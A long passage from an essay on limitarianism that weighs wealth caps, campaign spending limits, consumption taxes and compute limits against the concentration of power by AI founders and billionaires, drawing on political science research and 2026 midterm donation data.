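Robeyns also distinguishes a political limit of about $10 million, for laws and institutions to aim for, from an ethical limit of about $1 million that people choose for themselves. *Limitarianism and Capitalism* (Robeyns, 2025) describes the political form of her view as a "regulative ideal", a goal worth pursuing even if no society ever fully reaches it. Her 2024 book, *Limitarianism*, makes the broader case, adding that many fortunes have morally tainted origins, that they are incompatible with ecological sustainability,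 and that nobody deserves to be superrich.

Robeyns's two original arguments can favor different tax rates because of incentives. If the government takes everything above a line, people close to the line have little financial reason to produce more. According to Robeyns, most public economists think a top income tax rate of about 70% would raise the most money. Someone who wants to meet urgent needs should therefore prefer 70% to 100%, and Robeyns accepts this. Someone who wants political equality may think a 100% rate is worth the lost revenue. The 70% figure is for income, and the best rate for wealth could be quite different, but the same conflict would arise wherever a cap raised less than a tax. Only the democratic argument would then support a cap.

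### Whether governments follow the rich

The best-known study of who influences American policy is Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). It uses 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed policy change. Gilens had estimated how many people at different income levels supported each change, and checked whether it happened within four years. He and Page then compared the influence of people at the median income, people at the 90th percentile, and organised interest groups.

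Support from the 90th percentile strongly predicted whether a change would happen, with a coefficient of 0.76. The coefficient for average citizens was close to zero, meaning that more support from them hardly improved a proposal's chances once the other groups' views were taken into account. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence.

Average citizens can often get what they want even if politicians listen only to the affluent. In *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, Gilens separates influence over a policy from agreement with it, and notes that middle-income and affluent Americans want the same thing on many issues. In *When Do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that when the two groups disagreed, the rich won more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. The poor did slightly worse than both,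 and most of the inequality seemed to come from the ability of the middle and the rich to block policies.

Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, challenges the way Gilens and many later researchers measured influence. Gilens looked separately at policies on which two groups' support differed by more than ten percentage points, to find out whom politicians follow when people disagree. When he compared the 10th income percentile with the 90th, the coefficient was 0.02 for the poorer group and 0.46 for the affluent. Enns argues that choosing policies this way can hide the influence of the poor. The invented figures below show how, assuming equal numbers of policies in each row.

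| Who likes the policy more | Support among the poor | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 30% | 35% |
| The affluent | 50% | 45% |
| The poor | 50% | 25% |
| The poor | 70% | 35% |

Both among policies that the affluent like more and among those that the poor like more, an extra 20 percentage points of support from the poor raises the chance of adoption by ten points. But if a researcher combines all four rows, the average chance is 35% whether 30%, 50% or 70% of the poor are in favour, so the poor appear to have no influence, an effect known as Simpson's paradox.

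Enns created 1,000 artificial datasets in which both groups had the same influence, with a coefficient of 0.164. Gilens's method gave −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost exactly what it had found in the real data. When Enns adjusted the real data for the paradox, the coefficients became 0.33 and 0.31. But this doesn't establish equal influence, because the groups' opinions were so similar that, in further simulations, both seemed to matter even when policy followed only one of them. Enns concludes that Gilens's data can't show which income group politicians follow, although they do suggest that policy responds to the public as a whole.

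The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?*, doubts that this changes the political conclusion very much. Even in Enns's results, policies are more likely to be adopted when the affluent like them more than the poor do. In the invented table, a policy that half the poor support has a 45% chance of adoption if the affluent like it more and a 25% chance if they like it less. Enns is not convinced that this pattern benefits the affluent. In 1986, for example, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported cutting $700 million from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. Better odds of adoption would hardly have helped most affluent people, who opposed the cut. Enns suspects that billionaires, large companies or politicians themselves may be behind the pattern.

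Who counts as affluent matters even more for a wealth cap. A family at the 90th percentile had an income of just over $155,000 in 2022, which Enns says two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together. A cap of $10 million would affect almost none of these families. So even if Gilens and Page were entirely right, they would mainly have shown that people well below the cap have too much influence.

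Gilens and Page suspected that much of the influence they found belonged to multimillionaires and billionaires, but they couldn't test this. Gelman thinks influence must rise steeply towards the very top, and Enns agrees. Gelman also points out that rich donors couldn't win New York's mayoral election for Andrew Cuomo. Billionaires very plausibly have far more influence than other citizens, but these studies don't measure how much more, or how much of that influence a cap would remove.

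### Shielding politics from money

Many critics of the democratic argument reject its third premise. If the problem is that money buys political power, they say, governments should prevent that without capping wealth, for example by limiting campaign donations, funding public broadcasters and punishing corruption. The philosopher Dean Machin would let the superrich choose between a 100% tax on wealth above a certain level and losing some of their political rights.

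Alexandru Volacu and Adelin-Costin Dumitru (2019), in *Assessing Non-Intrinsic Limitarianism*, argue that a wealth limit places too great a burden on the rich if the aim is to protect political equality. They also think it would fail, because someone just below the limit could still spend far more on politics than most people.

Robeyns agrees that governments should adopt many of the alternative measures but thinks they will never be enough. A billionaire without a vote could still pay for a think tank and telephone a minister. Rich people also meet one another at expensive schools and clubs, and campaign law can't do much about that. Dick Timmer, another defender of limitarianism, replied to Volacu and Dumitru that a wealth limit can be a valuable step alongside other measures even if it doesn't achieve political equality on its own.

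Timmer's reply is fair, but the point about schools and clubs also counts against a cap, since someone who surrendered $9.9 billion would still have the same friends. A better reason to prefer a cap is that it reduces the money available for every way of buying influence, including ways that campaign laws miss because lawmakers didn't anticipate them. This advantage would be greater if AI created new ways of buying influence faster than governments could regulate them. Still, someone who thought campaign laws could provide most of the same protection with far fewer drawbacks would have good reason to start with them.

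### Whether a limit is a principle of its own

Robert Huseby argues in *The Limits of Limitarianism* (2022) that limitarianism is superfluous. We care about sufficiency if we limit wealth so that everyone can have enough, and about equality if we do it so that nobody has too much more influence than others. Being above the line doesn't seem to matter in itself in either case.

Robeyns can accept much of this, because from the beginning she presented her limit as a way of protecting other values and left open whether being rich is bad in itself. In reply to Huseby, she argued that a full theory of justice should combine several principles, and that an upper limit can be one of them. A speed limit, similarly, is useful even if driving at 80 miles an hour isn't wrong in itself. If Huseby is right, however, supporters of a cap have to show that it protects equality or meets needs better than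 the alternatives would, and can't simply say that somebody has too much.

Timmer's *Limitarianism: Pattern, Principle, or Presumption?* (2021) defends limits on wealth in two more modest forms. The first is a limit that guides policy, which people can support even if they disagree about what justice ultimately requires. The second is a presumption that, when we don't know enough to say what a just distribution would be, nobody should exceed the limit unless there is a good reason to allow it. Huseby criticised the presumption too, and Timmer partly revised his defence of it.

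A presumption against very large fortunes seems well suited to AI, since nobody knows how dangerous a particular fortune will be. It would put the burden of proof on the person who wants to keep $10 billion. But people would ask for exceptions, and the founders of AI companies would probably be the first, arguing that their work is too important to interrupt. Whoever granted the exceptions would have considerable power over those founders.

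### Free exchange

Robert Nozick raised a more fundamental objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), decades before anyone used the word limitarianism. He asks readers to imagine a society whose distribution of wealth they consider perfectly just. A million people then each choose to pay 25 cents extra to watch the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else. If everyone was entitled to their money before the games and gave it to him freely, Nozick asks, how could the result be unjust? To preserve the original distribution, the state would have to keep interfering with people's choices.

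A wealth cap interferes less than this suggests, because people can still make any exchange that keeps them below the limit. Chamberlain's $250,000, adjusted for half a century of inflation, would still be less than $10 million. But Nozick's objection would apply once enough fans had bought tickets to take Chamberlain over the limit, so this reply makes the objection less pressing without answering it.

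Robeyns points out that theories like Nozick's assume people acquired their property fairly, which is hardly ever true. That objection applies to many old fortunes, but less to a founder whose investors and customers all paid willingly. G. A. Cohen's reply in *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain* (1977) applies to founders too. He argued that the fans might not have paid if they had realised that Chamberlain's wealth could give him power over them, and that the transaction could also harm people who never bought a ticket. This is close to the democratic argument, because people who agree to make someone rich can't consent on everyone else's behalf to being ruled by that person.

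Nozick accepted some limits on property. He thought nobody had the right to take the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever they liked for water. But he also thought a researcher who invented a drug had the right to refuse to sell it cheaply, because other people would be no worse off than if the drug had never existed. On this view, an AI company that offered a new service would be much like the researcher. If it put people out of work and then controlled the only means of support they had left, it would be more like the owner of the waterhole.

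### If AI made everyone rich

Robeyns did not develop either argument with AI in mind, so applying them to AI takes some inference. If AI ended poverty and serious disadvantage and solved the large shared problems, the needs argument would no longer apply. But the benefits would have to reach everyone first. If AI replaced workers before governments had found another way to support them, more people would be in need while the largest fortunes grew, and the argument would be stronger during that period than it is today.

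AI could also weaken the premise that money above the line does nothing for its owner. Robeyns notes that being able to afford spicy food was once a sign of wealth, and she expects the line to change with time and place. If AI led to an expensive treatment that added decades of healthy life, a second $10 million might greatly benefit someone who now has no real use for it. The line would then have to rise, at least until everyone could afford the treatment.

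General prosperity would do less to weaken the democratic argument. Suppose every household had $1 million and one person had $100 billion. Most people could afford a political donation, which would be an improvement on the present. But 100,000 households would have to pool everything they owned to match that person's fortune, and they would have to agree on how to use the money. The argument would lose its force only if wealth no longer brought political power. Cheap AI labour could make wealth and political power even harder to separate, because someone with enough money would depend less on the friends and officials who now help rich people get their way.

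A riches line would be little use in such a world, since everyone might be above it. The limit would have to be relative, but Robeyns lists how to set a limit that protects democracy as one of the questions that still need research. The studies of American policy don't give a number either.

AI could also make the agreement between income groups that Gilens describes less reliable. In his data, the policy preferences of middle-income and affluent people have a correlation of 0.94. If rich people no longer needed educated and healthy workers because of AI, their preferences could diverge from everyone else's. Middle-income people would then have to depend on their own influence, which Gilens and Page estimated at close to zero and which Enns thinks their data can't measure.

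## Limits on spending instead of owning

If the harm comes from how people use a fortune, the law could let them keep it and limit only what they do with it. A billionaire who spends $500 million on an election may reach millions of voters, while one who leaves $10 billion in a savings account influences almost nobody. Under such limits, founders would still have a financial reason to build companies, and the government wouldn't have to confiscate shares or find buyers for them.

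Common Dreams' *Billionaire Wealth Is Destroying US Democracy*, an opinion piece from just before the November 2026 midterm elections, argues that some people can get richer without making others poorer, but that nobody can gain political power without reducing someone else's. It proposes taxing large fortunes, though a limit on political spending would fit this argument better. The US Supreme Court has ruled out most such limits, so people who would prefer one may have to settle for a tax.

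### Donations and expenditures

The American rules go back to *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision. After the Watergate scandal, Congress had limited both donations to candidates and spending on their behalf. An individual could give a candidate up to $1,000 per election and spend up to $1,000 a year on independent advertising for or against a particular candidate.

The Court upheld the limit on donations and struck down the limit on spending. It reasoned that a donation mainly expresses support, which a small donation does almost as well as a large one, and that a large donation may also be part of a corrupt bargain. But a limit on spending directly reduces how much people can say and how many others they can reach. The Court thought independent spending carried less risk of corruption because the spender and the candidate had not arranged it together.

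The Court also held that the government may not restrict some people's speech to make other people's relatively louder. The government can therefore justify a limit to prevent bribery, but not to make political influence more equal, which is the aim that matters most to supporters of a cap.

In 2010, *Citizens United* extended the freedom to spend independently on elections to corporations and unions. Individuals had had that freedom since *Buckley*, so the ruling changed less for billionaires than is often assumed. A lower court's decision later that year probably helped them more, because it allowed super PACs, which are groups that only spend independently, to accept donations of any size. Candidates can accept only $3,500 from an individual and national parties only $44,300, according to Yeni Şafak's *Dark money super PACs pour $1B into US midterm races*.

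The Court has since moved further from limits. In June 2026 it ruled six to three that parties may spend without limit in coordination with their own candidates, as CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down coordinated campaign spending limits* (2026) reports. The dissent warned of "untold harm" to the political system, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court strikes down campaign coordination limits* (2026). The ruling left the limits on individual donations in place, but a ceiling on what one person may spend independently would require a constitutional amendment or a Court willing to overturn *Buckley*.

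The free-speech objection would matter even without these rulings. Under a spending ceiling, someone who had reached the limit could break the law by buying another advertisement against a war. Officials would also have to decide which messages counted as political, including some that criticised their own superiors.

Supporters can reply that a ceiling restricts the amount of paid speech and not its content, and that voters have limited attention, so if one person buys most of the advertising, everyone else becomes harder to hear. Canada's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Harper v. Canada* in 2004, when it upheld a C$150,000 limit on what a person or group outside the parties could spend on advertising in a national campaign. The dissenting judges thought this was too little to reach voters across the country. That is a good objection to a limit that low, but a $10 million limit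 would leave almost everyone as free to advertise as they are now.

### How ceilings work elsewhere

Britain limits a party's spending in the year before a general election to about £54,000 for each constituency it contests, or some £34 million if it stands throughout Great Britain. But Britain has traditionally set no maximum on donations, which makes its system nearly the reverse of the American one. France limits both spending and donations. In the 2022 presidential election, a candidate who reached the second round could spend about €22.5 million, and an individual could give a candidate up to €4,600. The French state refunds part of a campaign's costs, and candidates who exceed the spending limit can lose the refund.

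Some of the best evidence on the effects of campaign spending limits comes from Brazil, which introduced them for its 2016 mayoral elections. *Money and Politics* (Avis, Ferraz and colleagues, 2022) compares municipalities just above and below a threshold in the formula that set the limits. Each municipality's limit depended on the most that any candidate there had spent in 2012. Where that sum was below about R$143,000, candidates could spend roughly R$108,000. Just above that threshold, the limit jumped to about R$134,000 because the formula adjusted for inflation over a longer period. The two groups of municipalities should otherwise have been similar, so the researchers could attribute differences between their elections to the limit.

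Stricter limits attracted more candidates, who were less wealthy and relied less on their own money. They also made incumbents less likely to win re-election, which counts against the common objection that limits protect incumbents by preventing challengers from spending enough to become known. But there was no significant short-run improvement in outcomes such as education and health, so the change in who ran and won may have done little for residents at first.

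The study compares stricter and looser limits on spending by candidates' campaigns in local elections. It is little evidence of what would happen if a country limited how much one billionaire could spend on other people's campaigns.

### What individuals spent in 2026

Elon Musk gave $515 million to support Republicans in the 2026 midterms, according to official filings cited in Infobae's *Elon Musk donó más de 500 millones de dólares en las elecciones* (2026), although his super PAC later refunded $20.3 million. This was about 0.06% of his fortune, the same proportion as a donation of around $800 from a household with the average American wealth of about $1.4 million.

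The table compares several of the largest donors' contributions with a hypothetical cap of $10 million per person per year. Since a federal election cycle lasts two years, the limit is $20 million for each donor, including each member of a pair. The figures other than Musk's come from a New York Times ranking in NDTV's *Who Is Funding 2026 US Midterms?* (2026) and run only to mid-October.

| Donor | Gave | Maximum under the cap | Reduction |
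|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | $515 million | $20 million | 96% |
| Richard and Elizabeth Uihlein | about $150 million | $40 million | 73% |
| Jeff Yass | $110.4 million | $20 million | 82% |
| George and Alexander Soros | $103.4 million | $40 million | 61% |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | $50 million | $40 million | 20% |

The cap would have reduced donations from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife by only a fifth. The same is true of much of the money that people spent to influence AI policy. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants light regulation of AI, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Each would have exceeded the cap by $5 million if he had given to nothing else. The two men and their firm gave $116.4 million in total, including donations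 to other causes such as cryptocurrency, but a cap on individuals would not limit the firm's share.

A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its fundraising arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News, 2026). Anthropic stipulated that its money must not go towards elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million, far below any cap discussed here.

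AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races. Their biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

The donors got few victories for their money. Only two of the 40 candidates whom Musk backed with at least $100,000 won, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026). He spent at least $215 million supporting Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas, but Paxton received just under 43% of the vote. Most Republicans whom the AI super PACs backed lost too. But it was a very bad year for Republicans, and nobody knows how these candidates would have done without the money.

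Donors may also gain influence without changing who wins. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats, where it could hardly affect the result but might earn the winner's goodwill. Politicians who saw what happened to Bores might also hesitate to propose AI laws. A spending cap could weaken that deterrent, but it would have to cover companies as well as people.

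### Limiting everything a person spends

A cap on total spending would apply to political advertising and yachts alike. The closest established idea is a progressive consumption tax, which charges people higher rates the more they spend. The economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed one in the 1950s, and Robert Frank has argued for another more recently. Taxpayers wouldn't have to keep every receipt, because the tax office could work out their spending from the money that came in and the money they saved:

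spending = income + sales of assets + new borrowing − purchases of assets − loan repayments

Suppose the person with $10 billion receives $50 million in dividends, sells shares for $200 million, borrows $100 million and buys other shares for $330 million. They have spent $20 million, twice what a cap of $10 million a year would allow. The formula also counts what rich people spend when they avoid income tax by living on loans secured against their fortunes, a practice Common Dreams criticises.

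The rate of a spending tax can exceed 100%. If the government charged 900% on spending above $10 million, someone already over that threshold would pay $10 million for a $1 million party. But someone with $10 billion could still afford the party, so even this tax would not cap spending. India and Sri Lanka both adopted Kaldor's version of the tax in the late 1950s and soon repealed it.

Bill Gates made a well-known case for taxing spending in a 2014 review of Thomas Piketty's work. He imagined three rich people: one invests in a business, one gives to charity, and one buys a yacht and a plane. He argued that the third should pay more tax than the others. That makes sense if the aim is to limit luxury, but if the aim is to limit power, the yacht is probably less of a concern than the business investment or the charitable giving.

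A cap on total spending could force the rich to save much more. An owner who earned 5% a year on $10 billion and could spend only $10 million a year would have to save the other $490 million, before taxes.

### Whether investment counts as spending

Under a consumption tax, buying shares counts as saving, not spending. If a $10 million annual spending cap worked the same way, someone with $10 billion could buy a controlling stake in an AI company for, say, $5 billion without using any of that year's allowance. They could then replace its directors and decide whom its systems serve.

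If investment did count, the same person could put no more than $10 million a year into any company, factory or data centre. The $107.3 billion that Anthropic raised when it listed would use up the annual allowances of 10,730 people. Large projects would have to rely on the state or on many people pooling limited sums in one company or fund.

Lawmakers would also have to choose between counting every purchase and counting only the amount by which a person's purchases exceed their sales. If sales offset purchases, someone could exchange a $10 billion holding in an ordinary index fund for shares in a single AI company without any of it counting toward the cap. If every purchase counted in full, even a cautious investor moving from shares into government bonds would soon reach the limit. Founders would do best under this version, because they got their stakes by starting a company rather than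 buying shares. The cap would also protect them from any other individual who wanted to buy control.

A compromise would count investment only when it gives someone substantial control, such as more than 5% of the votes in an AI developer or a television network. This would leave ordinary saving unaffected, and regulators in many countries already review takeovers and media purchases. This version seems to me the most workable, but it has little to do with how much anyone spends. It limits control of particular companies, and lawmakers could apply it to founders as well as buyers.

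Loans create a similar problem, because a lender receives a claim to repayment, which makes the loan an investment. Someone could lend $500 million to an ally's company and quietly forgive the debt years later. The law could count a loan as spending when the lender makes it and restore the allowance when the borrower repays it, but this would also restrict ordinary business lending. Guarantees would be harder to deal with, because the owner of a fortune could promise to repay a bank if the ally failed to, and would spend nothing unless that happened.

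If gifts did not count toward the cap, the person with $10 billion could give $10 million each to 100 allies, who could together spend $1 billion within their own limits. If gifts did count, the cap would prevent most philanthropy. Each of Anthropic's founders has pledged shares worth about $19 billion at the first day's price, and giving that away at $10 million a year would take about 1,900 years. The cap would therefore keep the money with the people whose power its supporters want to reduce. An exemption for charities would solve this, but it would also cover think tanks and foundations that the donor controls.

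The free-speech objection is harder to answer when the spending goes towards owning media. A cap that excluded investment would not have affected Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022, for which he paid $44 billion, about 85 times what he gave in the 2026 midterms. American campaign law generally exempts news reporting and editorials, since officials could otherwise punish a critical newspaper for overspending. But the exemption also lets a rich owner cover a newspaper's losses indefinitely in return for favourable coverage. Limiting how many outlets one person can own is better than limiting what that person spends, because nobody has to judge what the outlets publish.

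AI agents could do political work that now requires a large paid staff, such as writing to voters, researching opponents and lobbying officials. American law doesn't treat unpaid volunteers' time as a donation, so lawmakers would have to decide whether an AI agent was more like a volunteer or an employee. If the cap counted what the agent cost to run, it would become looser as AI got cheaper. At OpenAI's prices for its leading models, $10 million would have bought one trillion input tokens in April 2025 and eight trillion that August. If the cap instead counted what people would have charged for the same work, officials would have to set a wage for millions of hours of work that no person had done.

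### Limiting computing power

A limit on computing power itself would not loosen as computing got cheaper. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, propose physical limits on AI, though mainly for environmental reasons. They work in post-growth economics, which holds that rich countries should stop pursuing growth for its own sake and try to meet everyone's needs within environmental limits. They worry about the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency makes a technology cheaper and people use so much more of it that total energy use may rise. An energy tax raises the price of energy but leaves total use uncertain, so they also suggest resource caps, such as limits on data centres' energy use or "compute budgets".

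But a cap on total spending would not limit any one person's share. If a country restricted the electricity available to data centres, computing power would become scarcer and the richest buyers could outbid everyone else for it. O'Neill and colleagues don't rely on resource caps to prevent this. They also propose limits on individual income or wealth, and suggest turning leading AI developers into collectively owned non-profits or developing AI through a national or international institution. They argue that redistributing income is not enough for economic democracy because it leaves differences in wealth, and hence in power, untouched. The same objection applies to a cap on total spending.

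A government could limit individual power directly by giving every adult the same allowance of computing power. If people could sell their allowances, the rich would buy them. If sales were banned, anyone who wanted to train a large model would have to persuade many others to contribute their allowances. Altman's "universal basic compute" would not limit how much computing power the largest users could have.

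A fixed limit would permit more capable AI over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. If the amount required halved every eight months, then after two years the same limit would allow models that once needed eight times as much computing. The government would have to keep lowering the limit to hold capabilities steady, and would need a good estimate of how fast training methods were improving.

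Computing power is also hard to attribute to individuals. The chief executive of an AI company directs vast data centres without owning them personally, and could stay well below the limit if the law counted only the computing power that people bought for themselves. If the law counted all the computing power that people directed, nobody could run a leading AI company without exceeding the limit, and neither could the head of a government AI programme stay within it.

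## Whether large projects need large private fortunes

A strict limit on what one person may own or invest would prevent anyone from paying for a rocket company or a large data centre alone. Many people who would gladly tax billionaires oppose a cap for this reason. Their objection combines four claims:

1. Some very valuable projects need vast resources and a single plan.
2. People with large fortunes start these projects, or run them, better than anyone else would.
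3. A cap would stop those people.
4. The lost projects would be worth more than the protection gained.

Evidence that a project is enormous does not show that it depends on one rich person. If other funders can pay for it, a cap on individual wealth or spending can stop a rich person from funding the project without stopping the project itself.

### Who has paid for the largest projects

Some valuable projects cost enormous sums. The American government spent about $25 billion on the Apollo moon programme, well over $250 billion in today's money. The Financial Times calculated in the spring of 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, much of it on data centres and chips.

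Little of this money came from personal fortunes. Taxpayers funded Apollo, and the four companies mostly spend their own revenues and borrowed money. Their combined planned spending for a single year is about four-fifths of Musk's $890 billion fortune, so even the richest person in the world couldn't match it for two years.

Founders do control some of this spending. Mark Zuckerberg has 61% of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin have about half the votes at Alphabet. But Amazon and Microsoft have no controlling shareholder, and Amazon has since raised its planned spending to about $220 billion, more than Alphabet's. A company evidently doesn't need a founder in control to bet heavily on AI, at least once its rivals are doing so.

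Governments can also pool their money. European states built the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre particle accelerator, through CERN, the physics laboratory they share near Geneva. CERN's council approved the machine in 1994, and it started up in 2008. Apollo was quicker, making its first landing eight years after President Kennedy proposed it, even though polls in the 1960s often found that about half of Americans thought the government was spending too much on space.

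Governments also abandon projects. NASA cancelled its last three planned moon landings as its budget shrank, and in 1993 Congress cancelled an American rival to CERN's collider after spending about $2 billion on it. A billionaire with enough money could have continued either project if they still believed in it.

### What a personal fortune adds

SpaceX is the best modern example for opponents of a cap. Musk made about $180 million when eBay bought PayPal in 2002, and he put roughly $100 million of it into a rocket company that few investors would have backed. Its first three launches failed. The fourth reached orbit in September 2008, when the money had nearly run out, and that December NASA gave the company a $1.6 billion contract to carry cargo to the International Space Station.

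A cap could have prevented this. The Wealth Ceiling Project's limit of $100 million today is equivalent to about $55 million in 2002. Under that limit, Musk could have provided only about half of what he put into SpaceX and none of the $70 million he put into Tesla. Under Robeyns's $10 million limit, he could hardly have started. Other people might have made up the difference, and a venture fund run by his former PayPal colleagues did invest $20 million shortly after the third failure. But raising that money would have been much harder in 2002, before SpaceX had built anything.

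The example of SpaceX supports a high cap better than no cap. Musk needed a fortune of less than $200 million to start the company. It later grew with money from customers, governments and outside investors, so its success doesn't show that he needed $890 billion.

Jeff Bezos said in 2017 that he was selling about $1 billion of Amazon shares a year to pay for Blue Origin. The company first reached orbit in January 2025, more than 24 years after he founded it, whereas SpaceX took six. Few outside investors would have waited that long, so his fortune kept the project going. But it may also have let the company move slowly, because Blue Origin didn't have to succeed before the money ran out.

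### Whether progress depends on tycoons

In April 2026, The Economist's *Could AI’s leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?* argued that tycoons are "a necessary condition of innovation" because they bring new technologies to the mass market, even though other people often invent them.

The magazine examined 11 waves of technology in America over 150 years and, for each one, picked the five people who did most to control and popularise it. It ranked them by the peak revenue, workforce and market value of their companies, by their personal wealth, and by a subjective estimate of how firmly they controlled their companies. Where it could, it compared these figures with the economy or population of the time. Henry Ford came first. John D. Rockefeller was richer, and his fortune was around 1.5% of American GDP, but Ford employed about 0.15% of the country's population in 1925 and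 his family owned the whole company.

This ranking measures how powerful successful tycoons became. It can't show whether their technologies would have spread without them, because it doesn't include technologies that spread without a tycoon. On that question, The Economist relies on two economics papers. Shari Eli and colleagues find that Ford's cheap Model T largely explains why Americans were the first to adopt cars widely. Ufuk Akcigit and colleagues conclude that "transformative entrepreneurs" play a crucial role in turning inventions into long-run growth.

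Both findings could be true without anyone needing a large fortune in advance. Ford started his company in 1903 with $28,000 in cash from a dozen investors, and became very rich because the Model T succeeded. The car made up more than 40% of the cars on American roads by 1917, two years before he bought out the other shareholders.

But those shareholders did obstruct Ford. The Dodge brothers sued because he wanted to spend the company's profits on expansion and cheaper cars instead of dividends, and a court ordered the company to pay out about $19 million. Ford bought them out the same year. If a cap had prevented the buyout, he would have had to keep working with investors who wanted their money sooner.

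The economist Dean Baker replied within days in Truthdig's *Why We Don't Need Billionaires*. He called the magazine's argument largely tautological, because societies let people become extremely rich by gaining control of important technologies, so it is no surprise that extremely rich people spread them. He also pointed to technologies that made nobody extremely rich. Jonas Salk never patented his polio vaccine, and the developers of insulin sold their rights for $1 each. Douglas Engelbart invented the computer mouse at a research institute, and the internet grew out of a military project.

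The mouse is a weak counterexample to a claim about popularising inventions, since Baker accepts that Steve Jobs and Apple popularised it. The polio vaccine is a much stronger one because it reached nearly everyone. It is also a good example of pooling, since millions of Americans sent small sums to the March of Dimes, the charity that paid for much of Salk's research and for the huge trial of his vaccine in 1954.

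Baker would rather change the rules that produce large fortunes than cap wealth. He proposes shorter patents, more public research and a tax on financial trades. He estimates that Americans will spend over $750 billion this year on medicines that would cost less than $150 billion without patents and similar protections. If his reforms worked, fewer people would reach a cap, and the government would have to replace some of the private research that patents now encourage.

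The Economist also gives a reason to doubt that AI needs tycoons. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google's AI division all rank in the bottom half of its list. Altman answers to a board that briefly removed him in 2023, Amodei owns a small part of his company, and Hassabis has a boss. All three have led some of the most expensive projects in history with other people's money rather than a great fortune of their own.

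### How many people it takes to replace a billionaire

The table shows how many people, each with a fortune exactly at the cap, would have to pool their money to raise $100 billion.

| Cap per person | Each stakes everything | Each stakes a tenth | Each stakes 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| $100 million | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| $1 billion | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

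Under a $100 million cap, 1,000 people could fund the $100 billion project only by risking everything they owned. It would be more realistic for 100,000 people to stake $1 million each. Ordinary savers could also contribute through pension funds. Spread across all American households, the cost comes to about $750 each, or roughly 0.05% of their average wealth.

Stock markets already pool money on this scale. Anthropic raised slightly more than that when it listed, and thousands of smaller fortunes could in principle have supplied the money. A cap would transfer the wealth above it rather than destroy it, so the new owners could still pay for data centres. The country would have less to invest only if the government spent the proceeds instead of investing them, or if the cap led people to save less.

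Pooling works less well for a project that almost everyone considers foolish. Suppose an untested idea needs $1 billion and only one rich person in 100 believes in it. If wealth is capped at $100 million and each believer invests $10 million, a tenth of the maximum, the idea needs 100 believers and so about 10,000 potential backers. If only one in 1,000 believes in it, it needs about 100,000 potential backers. Without a cap, one believer with $10 billion could fund it by risking a tenth of their fortune.

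Finding and persuading backers also takes time, and the founder may have to reveal plans that a rival could copy. Investors who lose confidence may refuse to pay for another attempt. These problems matter most at the beginning, when the founder has little to show investors. By the time a project needs $100 billion, it has usually produced something they can judge.

Research on the dangers of AI was once unpopular, and much of its early funding came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. A strict cap on individual wealth or spending might have prevented some of the work that made people worry about concentrated AI power. Governments could fund such research now, but they showed little interest in it when those donors started.

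### How founders could keep their companies

A cap needn't limit the size of a company, but it could force a founder to give up most of the shares. *Can businesses flourish in a world with a cap on personal wealth?* (Claassen and Robeyns, 2024) gives the example of a founder who owns a company worth €50 million under a cap of €10 million. If every share has one vote, the founder must give up shares worth €40 million and keeps only 20% of the votes. The paper suggests a way around this, which is to separate the two rights a share normally carries, the right to vote and the right to part of the profits.

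The founder could instead issue one class of shares with only votes and another with only profit rights, then keep the votes and pass on the profit rights as the company grew. Zuckerberg already has a similar arrangement at Meta, where his shares carry only 13% of the profit rights.

Claassen and Robeyns describe several possible recipients for the profit shares. The tax authorities could collect them for a public fund that pays dividends to citizens, much as Alaska's oil fund does. The founder could give them to the company's workers through an employee ownership plan. About 6,500 such plans in the United States hold $2.1 trillion for 14 million employees. The founder could also transfer the company to a foundation, as founders have often done in Denmark, where foundations hold most of the votes in Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The founder would then lose direct control but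 could write the company's purpose into the foundation's charter and sit on its board.

This is a good answer to the worry that a cap would break up successful companies, but a poor one for someone who wants a cap because of AI. The founder of an AI company would lose most of their money but could still decide whom its systems serve. Mike Huben, a reader of the article, similarly objected that the founder could keep using the company to influence governments, and gave Zuckerberg as an example. Robeyns replied that the article addressed only whether privately held companies could survive under a cap.

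Huben also suspected that the proposal treated control as having no value. Buyers often pay extra for a controlling stake, so the votes in a large AI company could be worth far more than $10 million even without a right to profits. The founder would have to give up those votes to stay under the cap if the law counted their full value, but if the law ignored it, the cap would not cover the most dangerous part of the fortune.

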